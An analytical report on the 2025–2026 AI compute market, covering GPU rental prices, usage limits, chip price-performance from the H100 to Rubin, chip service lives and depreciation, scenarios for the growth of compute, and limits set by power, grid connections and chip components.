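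In the table, an H200 cost more than twice as much in November as an H100 did in October, although the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. The H200's larger memory can hardly explain the whole gap, so the two indices probably cover different kinds of contract. It is therefore safer to compare prices within one index than across the two.

### Usage limits and revenue

Subscribers also felt the shortage in the spring of 2026. In late March, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic made sessions use up their allowance faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week surged to four million.

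Providers would need some limit on flat-rate plans even with plenty of chips, so limits alone do not prove a shortage. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI compute, told Scientific American that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same $20 a month. The tightening in March is better evidence of a shortage, because Anthropic was giving paying customers less than before. Heim thinks developers chose to ration use rather than raise prices so that everyone kept some access.

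Revenue measures demand better than token counts do, because it excludes use that people would not pay for. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $25 billion about a quarter later, a 2.8-fold rise. Anthropic's spending on compute rose only 1.7-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026. Sales had grown faster than the supply of chips, which fits the timing of the limits. Whether such revenue can pay for the build-out also depends on costs and financing.

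Anthropic was still short of compute in the summer. In July it was reportedly discussing a $10 billion data-centre lease with Meta (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal*, 2026). In the third quarter it was still paying extra for short-term compute, which it would have had no reason to do if it had spare capacity.

### Whether efficiency reduces the need for chips

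Better software and smaller models keep lowering the computation needed for a given task. Sceptics conclude that the world will need fewer chips than companies are building. The usual reply is that cheaper AI leads people to use more of it, an effect that economists call the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who described it for coal. Both positions rest on the same equation:

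computation needed = number of tokens × computation per token.

If the computation per token falls by 60%, the number of tokens must grow more than 2.5-fold for total computation to rise. Whether it grows that much has to be measured, and the answer can change over time.

Recent figures support the reply. Kress said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May 2026, while weekly traffic on OpenRouter had grown 3.5-fold in three months and 35-fold in a year. At those rates, spending was rising despite the lower prices, and the amount of computation probably was too. But OpenRouter is a single marketplace, popular with developers who readily switch to cheap models, and its traffic was growing much faster than Google's, which grew tenfold in a year. Some of OpenRouter's growth may have been traffic that moved from other platforms. The figures also do not show how much of the extra use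 was due to lower prices, since the models improved too.

The best-known test of whether the new capacity is needed came in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of R1's base model had cost only about $5.6 million. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value, as many investors concluded that developers would soon need far fewer expensive chips.

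Chip sales nevertheless kept growing through 2025. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia had $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue, up 110% in a year and about as much as in the whole fiscal year that ended the day before the sell-off. Rents took longer to recover. They were still falling in the months after R1's release, so anyone who looked only at the rental price of an H100 in mid-2025 could have thought the sceptics were right.

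The episode refutes the prediction that investors acted on, but it is a weak test of the general claim. DeepSeek's gain was also less of a break from the past than it appeared, because prices had long been falling. GPT-4o, for example, launched in 2024 at a quarter to a sixth of what GPT-4 had cost. Around the same time, developers introduced models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and then agents that work for hours. These new uses probably raised demand more than lower prices did. The reply to the sceptics therefore holds only if people keep finding new uses worth paying for. Otherwise, each further gain in efficiency would leave chips idle.

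### Signs of excess capacity

If capacity really exceeded demand, rental prices for every generation of chip would fall for several months, faster than ageing explains, and customers would return chips that nobody else would rent at close to the old price. Some signs of this kind appeared in November 2026.

自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) describes a SemiAnalysis client report that SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering those H200s to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. Neither company has confirmed the report. Ornn's data showed a broader fall. By 24 November, H200 rents were 16% below their high earlier that month, B200 rents were down 8.8%, and B300 rents were 24%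 below their mid-October high. The chips' ageing would explain a drop of only 2% or 3% over such a period.

In the week to 28 November, however, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% and those of the H100 and H200 also rose, while the B300's fell another 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SpaceX's new price for small clusters was close to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid, so the cut may mainly have removed a premium that small customers paid during the shortage.

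Anthropic's decision has several possible explanations. The 50,000 H200s amount to about 0.1% of the compute in operation worldwide. At November's prices, an H200 cost $6.53 per H100e-hour and a B200 about $4, so a tenant that mainly needs arithmetic speed gets more for its money from newer chips. Anthropic rents its older SpaceX chips at Colossus 1, which SpaceX had struggled to connect to its other data centres because of delays between sites and mismatched chips, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

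Other developers may have rented too much. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass capacity on to others (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that new American export rules limiting Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips could also free capacity for American developers. Rents would then fall for a time even if use kept growing everywhere else.

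Nvidia's orders showed no weakness. Its Rubin chips brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of volume shipments, and the company raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next fiscal year from 70% to about 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Large cloud companies had Rubin systems running within about a month, half the time the previous generation took, so chips do not appear to be piling up in storage. But buyers order long before delivery, so these figures would not yet reflect a fall in demand that began in November.

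The evidence so far points to an easing of the shortage more than to a glut. Even SpaceX's discounted price of $5 for an H200 is about twice what an H100 cost in June 2025, although the H200 has more memory. A clearer test will come in early 2027, when either company will become able to cancel some of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, some from January and others from March. If Anthropic gives up much more capacity and SpaceX has to accept far less than $5 to fill it, the evidence of a glut will be much stronger.

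## Chip specifications and service lives: what happens to capacity if spending stops growing

If demand weakened and companies stopped raising their spending, the world's AI compute would still grow for several years. The rate of growth would depend on how much more compute per dollar each new generation of chips provides and how long owners keep old chips running.

### Compute per dollar

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what their owners paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100, and then roughly 100% a year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips. The table shows the main chips on sale in the last quarter of 2025.

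| Chip | Spending in the quarter | Compute per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | $0.6 billion | 1.0 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $15.5 billion | 1.8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $32.0 billion | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $1.3 billion | 4.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | $1.6 billion | 5.9 |

The comparison favours Google and Amazon because they pay only their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the basic Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to produce. It would sell for $25,600 at a gross margin of 75% and $12,800 at 50%. If competition pushed Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50%, customers would get a one-time doubling of compute per dollar without any improvement in the chip.

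It is unclear whether the price-performance of Google's TPUs is still rising. The average TPU that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had about 2.5 H100e of compute. If it cost $12,000, Epoch AI's central estimate for the seventh generation, it provided 5.4 times the H100's compute per dollar, slightly less than the v6e did. If it cost $8,000, as one research firm estimated, it provided 8.1 times as much.

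The GB300's score in the table also needs correcting. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format used, and takes the format with the highest result. For the GB300 this is the 4-bit format, in which it is 50% faster than the GB200, but its 8-bit speed is almost the same. Lockwood lists Nvidia's announced figures for the Rubin rack as 1.2 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second and 3.3 times the performance of a GB300 rack. That implies about 5 × 10¹⁵ for each GB300 chip, the same as a GB200.

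At 8-bit precision, the GB300 provides about 1.6 times the H100's compute per dollar, which is less than the GB200 provides because the GB300 costs more. Recalculating Epoch AI's series at 8 bits lowers its growth from 49% to about 40% a year, which also agrees better with the sales record. In 2025, spending on the chips in the series rose 63%, and 8-bit compute per dollar rose 68%. Together, these increases make the compute added that year 2.7 times the previous year's, the same as Epoch AI's separate estimate.

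Three years is a short period to base a forecast on, especially when it includes one large change of chip generation. An older Epoch AI study found that price-performance doubled every 2.95 years for the top graphics processors (26% a year) and every 2.3 years for chips measured at 16-bit precision (35% a year). The scenarios below assume 30% a year, which is between these two rates and somewhat cautious compared with the recent record.

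### What Rubin adds, and what comes from shorter numbers

Rubin's rated 8-bit speed is about 3.5 times that of the GB200, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*. Three changes account for it. Nvidia increased the number of processing blocks from 160 to 224, raised the clock speed by 25% and doubled the width of the units that multiply matrices:

1.4 × 1.25 × 2 = 3.5.

The doubling applies only to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, Chu and colleagues put the gain at 1.6-fold, matching the 60% increase in the number of transistors.

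Rubin also costs more and uses more power. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts the full cost of owning and running one chip at $3.57 an hour for Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. A Rubin chip can draw 2,300 watts, or 1,800 in a more efficient setting, compared with about 1,200 for the GB200. The table gives the gain at each step, using purchase prices for the first step and hourly ownership costs for the second.

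| Measure | H100 to GB200 | GB200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed per chip | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| 8-bit speed per dollar | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 1.8× | 0.8× |
| 8-bit speed per watt of chip power | 1.5× | 1.8–2.3× |
| 16-bit speed per watt of chip power | 1.5× | 0.8–1.1× |

*NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (gu-log, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's own figures for the gain in 8-bit speed per watt as 47% and 83%. These match the table if Rubin runs at its full 2,300 watts.

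Each step took about two years, so 8-bit compute per dollar has grown by about a third a year. But for work that needs 16-bit numbers, Rubin provides less compute per dollar than the chip it replaces. Over the longer run, Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed per chip rose 36% a year. The chips have also become larger, more expensive and hotter, so the gain per dollar or per watt may be smaller.

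Shorter number formats bring real gains to developers who can use them, and most current training and inference can use 8 bits. But developers can move from 16 bits to 8, and from 8 to 4, only once each, and there is little room to go below 4. Rubin can store a model's weights in about 3 bits each, but it expands them to 8 bits before multiplying, so this saves memory without speeding up the arithmetic.

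Tests on real models show a wider range of gains than the specifications. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, NVIDIA advertises up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt for Blackwell as for Hopper, and up to ten times as many for Rubin as for Blackwell. CoreWeave measured a tenfold gain on a pre-production Rubin rack running DeepSeek's R1 model at 150 tokens a second for each user, but its baseline was a GB200 with 2025 software. Ibarra and colleagues compared the same Rubin results with a GB300 running July 2026 software, and found that Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds of up to 100 tokens a second and about four times as many at 200. At the slower speeds, Rubin's cost per token was about two thirds of the GB200's.

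At ordinary speeds, the gain per watt is close to what one would expect from the 8-bit ratings, and the gain per dollar is a little smaller. Rubin's software is still immature, and its larger and faster memory should help more with long agent sessions than with the short requests in this test. Better software also improves older chips, which is one reason the tenfold figure shrinks so much when measured against a current baseline.

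### What has shipped and what comes next

Nvidia released Rubin in the second half of 2026, as planned. By then, the B300 had become the company's main product. The Decoder reported in January that the B300 generated most of Nvidia's AI revenue and that the H100's share had dropped below 10%.

Rubin should spread faster than Blackwell did. It runs the low-level programs that engineers wrote for Blackwell, and its trays have no internal cables, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang said cut each tray's assembly time from two hours to five minutes. The next architecture, Feynman, will stack silicon in layers, and engineers will have to rewrite many of those programs for it, as they did when they moved from Hopper to Blackwell. Buyers may therefore need longer to get full use out of Feynman. Rubin's competitors include Amazon's Trainium3, AMD's MI455X and Google's eighth-generation TPU.

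### How long chips stay in service

AI chips rarely wear out before their owners stop wanting them. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, where faulty processors and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. But most of these interruptions ended with a restart, as Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year.

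Those rates come from only six replaced cards, two of them H100s, and a university's computers may be under less strain than those in a commercial cluster. Even so, at 0.82% a year, 96% of the chips would still be working after five years, compared with 62% if the 9% figure described permanent failures.

Cloud companies have kept old chips in service for a long time. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after it first offered them, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years. These are the ages of the products, and individual chips may have been newer.

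Rents better indicate when an owner would want to switch a chip off. According to Zeoli, Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and the chip now rents for $1.02 to $1.58. Power and space in a data centre cost about $0.40 an hour. If the rent keeps falling from about $1.30 at its average rate of 18% a year, it will reach that running cost in another six years. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029.

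The A100's rent has held up partly because chips of all kinds are scarce. If the rent fell by 35% a year instead, it would reach the chip's running cost in less than three years. The A100's working life would still end about nine years after its launch.

### The depreciation dispute

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life as an annual charge called depreciation. A longer assumed life lowers the annual charge and raises reported profit. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all assumed four years in 2020 and six by 2024, according to theCUBE Research.

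Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of server life in opposite directions in 2025. Amazon cut the life of some servers from six years to five and retired others early, with an immediate charge of about $920 million. Behind the Balance Sheet quotes Amazon's explanation, an "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Meta extended the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. According to Hudson Labs, the changes raised Amazon's depreciation that year by $1.4 billion and lowered Meta's by $2.9 billion.

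Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argues that the chips' true service life is two to three years. He estimates that the large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years, based on how long the chips stay in use.

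*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) finds the companies' estimates reasonable. Accounting rules define an asset's useful life as the time the company expects to use it, so Amazon and Meta can assign different lives to similar servers and both be right. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from their cost before depreciating them, which brings its annual charge closer to that of a company that keeps them longer. And a company that assumes too long a life will have to report the loss later, as Amazon did. This last point is less reassuring for now, because few of the disputed chips are old enough for an error to show.

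The investment analyst Brightman makes a different argument, reported in Fortune (2026). He considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase and running costs plus a return on the money invested. By that test, he says, a chip's life is much shorter than the five or six years assumed in company accounts. The test is sensible for judging whether the chip was a good investment, but not for predicting when its owner will switch it off. The purchase price is already spent, so the owner gains by running the chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

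The same distinction weakens a common defence of the companies, which is that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this point in November. Rajgopal (2026) responds in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment doesn't pay.

Zeoli himself criticises the timing of the depreciation charges. His example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and about $12,000 a year by its fourth. The chip makes half of its six-year earnings in the first two years, but straight-line depreciation charges the same $6,667 every year. Depreciation therefore rises from 21% of the chip's earnings in the first year to 56% in the last.

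Most chips in a fast-growing fleet are young, so depreciation takes a smaller share of what the fleet earns. Zeoli calculates that depreciation would take 29% of a fleet's net earnings if the fleet grew 75% a year, and 40% if it did not grow at all. If spending levelled off, reported profit margins would therefore shrink by about ten percentage points, even if every chip kept working and no company changed its accounting. This calculation may overstate the effect, because chips bought in 2023 earned unusually high rents at first, and rents on older chips rose again in 2026.

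None of these accounting choices removes a chip from service. For estimating how many chips are in use, the evidence supports a service life of at least five years, as long as owners have spare power.

### Three paths for spending

The scenarios below start from the existing stock, add each year's additions and subtract retirements, where

additions = spending × compute per dollar.

The stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, including 13 million added that year. If 2.5 times as much were added in 2026, the stock would reach 52.5 million. In the model, from 2027, compute per dollar rises 30% a year and owners retire each chip after five years. To determine when chips retire, the model splits the seven million H100e sold before 2025 into 0.3 million sold in 2022, 1.5 million in 2023 and 5.2 million in 2024, roughly in line with Epoch AI's sales data.

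Spending then either grows 70% a year, stays at its 2026 level, or halves in 2027 and stays there. Figures in the table are in millions of H100e. Retirements are the same in every case, because all the chips that retire by 2030 were bought by 2025.

| Year | Retired | Added, +70% a year | Stock | Added, flat | Stock | Added, halved | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 32.5 | 52.5 |
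| 2027 | 0.3 | 71.8 | 124 | 42.3 | 94.5 | 21.1 | 73.3 |
| 2028 | 1.5 | 159 | 281 | 54.9 | 148 | 27.5 | 99.3 |
| 2029 | 5.2 | 351 | 627 | 71.4 | 214 | 35.7 | 130 |
| 2030 | 13.0 | 775 | 1,389 | 92.8 | 294 | 46.4 | 163 |

If spending stays flat, the stock of compute grows 1.8-fold in 2027, 1.57-fold in 2028, 1.45-fold in 2029 and 1.37-fold in 2030. Growth settles at 1.3-fold a year in 2031, when the many chips bought in 2026 are retired. The amount added still rises each year, so this would be a continuing expansion. Spending would have to fall by 23% a year to keep annual additions level.

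If spending halved, additions to computing capacity would fall by 35% in 2027 and not regain their 2026 level until 2029. Chip makers would see this as the end of a surge. The total stock of capacity would still triple in four years, because even the reduced additions of 2027 would exceed the whole stock at the end of 2025. Annual growth in the stock would slow to 1.17-fold in 2031, as chips from the last boom year retire, and then recover to 1.3-fold.

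In the first case, the stock in 2030 is almost five times as large as with flat spending. This requires spending in 2030 to be more than eight times its 2026 level, so the case mainly shows how much the outcome depends on spending.

Changing the assumed service life affects these results less than the dispute over depreciation might suggest. With flat spending, the stock in 2030 would be 219 million H100e if chips lasted three years, 294 million if they lasted five, and 314 million if they lasted eight. The differences are limited because most of the compute in 2030 would be in chips bought during the previous three years. A short life matters more after a spending cut. If spending halved and chips lasted only three years, the stock would grow by only 4% in 2029 and reach 110 million H100e in 2030.

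### If chips stop getting cheaper

The price of a given amount of compute could fall more slowly than it has. Chu and colleagues estimated in February that a Rubin system would cost about 45% more per chip than a GB300 system, and expected memory prices to keep rising. Half of Rubin's gain over the GB200 came from the doubling that applies only to short numbers. If Feynman improves only through more transistors and a faster clock, compute per dollar may grow much more slowly. The next table keeps spending flat and varies that growth.

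| Yearly growth in compute per dollar | Growth of stock in 2027 | Stock in 2030 | Growth of stock in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.61× | 163 million | none |
| 15% | 1.71× | 219 million | 1.15× |
| 30% | 1.80× | 294 million | 1.30× |
| 40% | 1.86× | 356 million | 1.40× |

Growth in 2027 hardly depends on the assumed rate of chip improvement, because it comes mainly from adding another year of purchases to a small stock. By 2031, growth depends entirely on that rate. Even if chips did not improve, the stock would triple between 2026 and 2030 before it stopped growing.

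The stock of AI compute would shrink only if spending fell and compute per dollar also stopped improving. If spending halved and compute per dollar stayed flat, the stock would peak at 98 million H100e in 2030. It would then fall by a sixth in 2031, four years after the spending cut, as the chips bought in 2026 retired and smaller purchases replaced them. In this scenario, the build-out would be a one-time surge in the full sense.

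### If power stops growing

Flat spending would still add about as many gigawatts of chips every year. A harsher limit would be a fixed supply of power, with owners replacing old chips in existing buildings. Then

stock = power capacity × average compute per watt,

and the stock can grow only as fast as the average chip in use becomes more efficient.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of new hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. That matches Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that efficiency at 16 bits had doubled every two years. Over the two generations from the H100 to Rubin, efficiency at 8 bits rises by 28% to 36% a year, depending on Rubin's power setting, so 40% may be slightly optimistic.

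The world's fleet of chips is very young, so replacing the oldest ones would add little capacity at first. If efficiency has improved 40% a year since 2022, chips added in 2026 use about half of the fleet's power, and those from 2022 only 2%. With a five-year life, owners would have almost nothing to replace in 2027. If the fleet had equal amounts of chips of every age, replacing the oldest each year would raise capacity by the full 40%.

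The table assumes that power stops growing at the end of 2026. In one case owners replace each chip when it is five years old, and in the other they replace the least efficient fifth of the fleet, by power, every year. Figures are again in millions of H100e.

| Year | Added, five-year wait | Stock | Added, a fifth replaced yearly | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 32.5 | 52.5 |
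| 2027 | 1.6 | 53.8 | 18.5 | 65.2 |
| 2028 | 8.1 | 60.4 | 25.9 | 82.1 |
| 2029 | 28.0 | 83.2 | 36.3 | 107 |
| 2030 | 69.9 | 140 | 50.8 | 145 |

Both routes lead to almost the same stock in 2030, but chip sales and growth before then differ greatly. If owners wait, chip sales fall by 95% in 2027 and the stock grows by about 2%. Replacement demand alone cannot support the chip industry soon after a boom, because so few chips are old enough to need replacing. If owners replace a fifth of the fleet each year, the stock grows by 24% in 2027 and 35% in 2030, with chip spending at about 40% of its 2026 level. The result is not far below the case in which spending halves. With efficiency gains of 30% a year, the stock would reach 113 million H100e in 2030 instead of 145 million.

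Early replacement means discarding chips that still earn more than they cost to run, so owners would do it only if new chips could earn enough more from the same power. Epoch AI's figures suggest that replacing Hopper chips already makes sense. A new gigawatt costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks, and with Rubin chips it provides about 2.5 million H100e. Refilling an old Hopper gigawatt saves the $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works but loses the 0.69 million H100e that were there. The net gain per billion dollars is:

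- 66,000 H100e for a new gigawatt of Rubin chips;
- 70,000 H100e for Rubin in place of Hopper;
- 50,000 H100e for Rubin in place of Blackwell.

Replacing Hopper chips is therefore about as cost-effective as building a new site, even without counting the old chips' resale value. Replacing Blackwell chips is worthwhile only where new power is hard to get. A power shortage would thus shorten the service life of older chips, even if they still worked well.

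In practice, however, new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling, as Rajgopal notes. When the GB200 arrived, many data centres could not handle racks that drew more than 100 kilowatts, and Nvidia offered a version that spread the same chips over two racks. Nvidia sells no such version of the Rubin rack, whose 72 chips alone draw between 130 and 166 kilowatts. Owners of older halls could instead buy Rubin in servers of eight chips, but they would lose the fast links across a whole rack that help with large models.

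This difficulty mostly affects halls built before Blackwell. Under the assumptions above, chips bought up to 2024 use slightly less than a quarter of the fleet's power. Many of the halls that opened in 2025 and 2026 already have liquid cooling and racks of more than 100 kilowatts, and the Rubin rack closely resembles its predecessor. But the older halls also hold the least efficient chips, so replacing those would bring the largest gain. If refitting a hall cost as much as building a new one, the saving of $12 billion a gigawatt would disappear, and replacing Hopper with Rubin would yield only about 48,000 H100e per billion dollars. Owners would then do better to build new sites wherever they could get the power.

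## Power, memory and chip factories: what could limit further growth

A company with enough money to keep building still needs more electricity, memory, processors and permits, each of which can take years to obtain. The effect on growth depends on the kind of limit. A delay moves the build-out later but leaves its growth rate unchanged. A cap on the rate holds yearly growth below what buyers want. A ceiling on total compute eventually stops growth.

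The table shows yearly additions under each limit, with additions in 2026 set to 100 and the stock at the end of that year set to about 160. Buyers are assumed to want 2.5 times as much each year as the year before.

| Year | No limit | One-year delay | Growth capped at 1.5-fold | Stock capped at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 250 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 2028 | 625 | 250 | 225 | 590 |
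| 2029 | 1,563 | 625 | 338 | replacements only |
| 2030 | 3,906 | 1,563 | 506 | replacements only |

Only the ceiling on the total produces a one-time surge, but a delay can look like one while it lasts. In the second column, which shows a delay, additions stay flat for a year and then grow as fast as before. A flat year is therefore strong evidence of a one-time surge only if buyers have also stopped ordering.

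### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Sites built for AI used roughly a third of that, and their consumption rose 50% in the year.

The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, gives a slightly higher figure for 2030 than the agency's earlier base case (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The research firm Gartner expects faster growth (James, *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware*, 2026).

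| Forecast | Starting point | 2030 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA base case | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh | 14% |
| IEA, November 2026 | 485 TWh in 2025 | about 1,000 TWh | 16% |
| Gartner, July 2026 | 565 TWh in 2026 | over 1,200 TWh | at least 21% |

These amounts are small compared with the world's electricity consumption. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that it will grow 3.8% in 2027, to about 30,700 TWh. That one-year increase of some 1,120 TWh is more than twice the five-year increase for data centres in the base case. World electricity supply is therefore far from limiting AI compute.

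Power could cap the growth rate by about 2029. If additions reached 32.5 million H100 equivalents in 2026, they needed about 26 GW of IT power at Blackwell's efficiency. New hardware becomes about 40% more efficient each year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in added compute requires 1.8-fold growth in added power (2.5 ÷ 1.4). At that pace, companies would add about 150 GW in 2029. With typical cooling and usage, the new sites would consume roughly 1,200 TWh a year, slightly more than the expected increase in global electricity consumption in 2027.

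The IEA expects far less growth than this. In its base case, electricity use at AI sites triples between 2025 and 2030. With efficiency improving 40% a year, that would support about 16 times as much compute (3 × 1.4⁵), or roughly 320 million H100e. This is close to the 294 million in the previous section's flat-spending scenario, so the IEA's base case is roughly consistent with spending on chips having already stopped growing.

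The IEA's base case, in which AI sites use 465 TWh in 2030, looks too low. It needs growth of only 25% a year, while the IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of large AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, or roughly doubled each year. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the November outlook also counts 93 large AI sites under construction, with about 50 GW of capacity. If all of them open by 2030 and draw 70% of their capacity on average, they will use 307 TWh a year. Adding the roughly 155 TWh that AI sites used in 2025 gives 462 TWh, which leaves almost nothing in the base case for smaller sites or for projects that start after 2026.

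Shortages of energy equipment and chips kept the IEA from raising its near-term outlook despite the boom in investment, according to Kauf (2026) in *Key questions on energy and AI*. The agency's model starts from the IT industry's projections of server shipments, which in the base case reach about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, less than Epoch AI's sales trend implies for 2026. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, a press summary of the November outlook, puts total new data-centre capacity by 2030 at 120 GW. Over five years that averages 24 GW a year, half of what Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect in 2027 alone.

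### Grid connections, transformers and turbines

Getting power to a particular site is harder than generating it. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. In many places the wait for a grid connection is five to ten years. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) counts more than 2,500 GW of projects of all kinds stalled in connection queues worldwide. It estimates that better grid technology and rule changes could make room for up to 1,600 GW of them.

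Grid-connection queues are a poor measure of future demand. In Texas, the queue of large electricity users, about three quarters of them data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. In Britain, the 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's present peak, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will not build most of this, but grid operators have to study each application, so speculative projects slow the serious ones.

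Equipment is scarce as well. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer, which changes the voltage of the supply, and around five years for a large gas turbine. For any such product,

waiting time = unfilled orders ÷ yearly output.

If the wait for turbines stays at five years, it only delays buyers, who can still expand at the pace they want by ordering early enough. But if the wait keeps lengthening, the factories' output limits the growth rate. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. If orders had matched output until then and output stayed the same, each further year of orders at the new level would add 0.7 years to the wait. Turbines therefore limit the growth rate until manufacturers expand production.

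Grid connections are more of a delay than a hard limit, because developers have ways around them. They can move to a less crowded region, or accept a connection that lets the grid operator cut their supply when demand is high. Batteries make those cuts easier to accept, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of them by 2030. Developers also have a strong incentive to avoid delays. The servers and networks in a gigawatt site cost $26 billion, so if they have a useful life of five years, each idle month wastes about $430 million.

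### Power plants built on site

Some developers avoid the grid by building their own gas-fired plants. Kauf puts the American pipeline of such projects at 47 GW. Satellite images show that companies have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of them. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15–27 GW worldwide by 2030. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary on the agency's work, cites a broader count of on-site power, with 70 GW proposed and 5.6 GW under construction.

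A site without a grid connection also needs spare generating capacity, because AI servers can change their power draw by more than half of their rated capacity within a second and turbines have to stop for repairs. The IEA calculates that developers must install 30–70% more capacity than the site needs, so a one-gigawatt data centre requires 1.3 to 1.7 GW. Large turbines also have a waiting list, so developers who use them to avoid the queue for a grid connection still have to wait.

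On-site power plants can shorten the delay for some data centres, but they cannot replace the grid. Gas turbines worked well for Colossus 2, while Meta's Hyperion is still waiting for the gas plants that will supply it. The top of the IEA's range for on-site power, 27 GW by 2030, is only about enough to power the chips sold in 2026.

### Packaging, memory and processors

An AI chip combines a processor, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging that joins them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors and does most of the packaging. It places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a method called CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. All three inputs have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

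How far a shortage limits AI chips depends on how much of the supply AI already takes:

growth in AI's use of an input = growth in total supply × growth in AI's share.

Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates how much of each input the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. The last column shows how much their use could grow if total supply stayed the same and they took all of it.

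| Input | Share used in 2025 | Largest possible gain from a higher share |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | 1.1-fold |
| HBM | over 90% | 1.1-fold |
| Advanced processors | about 12% | 8-fold |

AI chip designers who need more processors can outbid phone and PC makers. But they have to wait for new capacity in packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Epoch AI considers those two the main bottlenecks of 2025.

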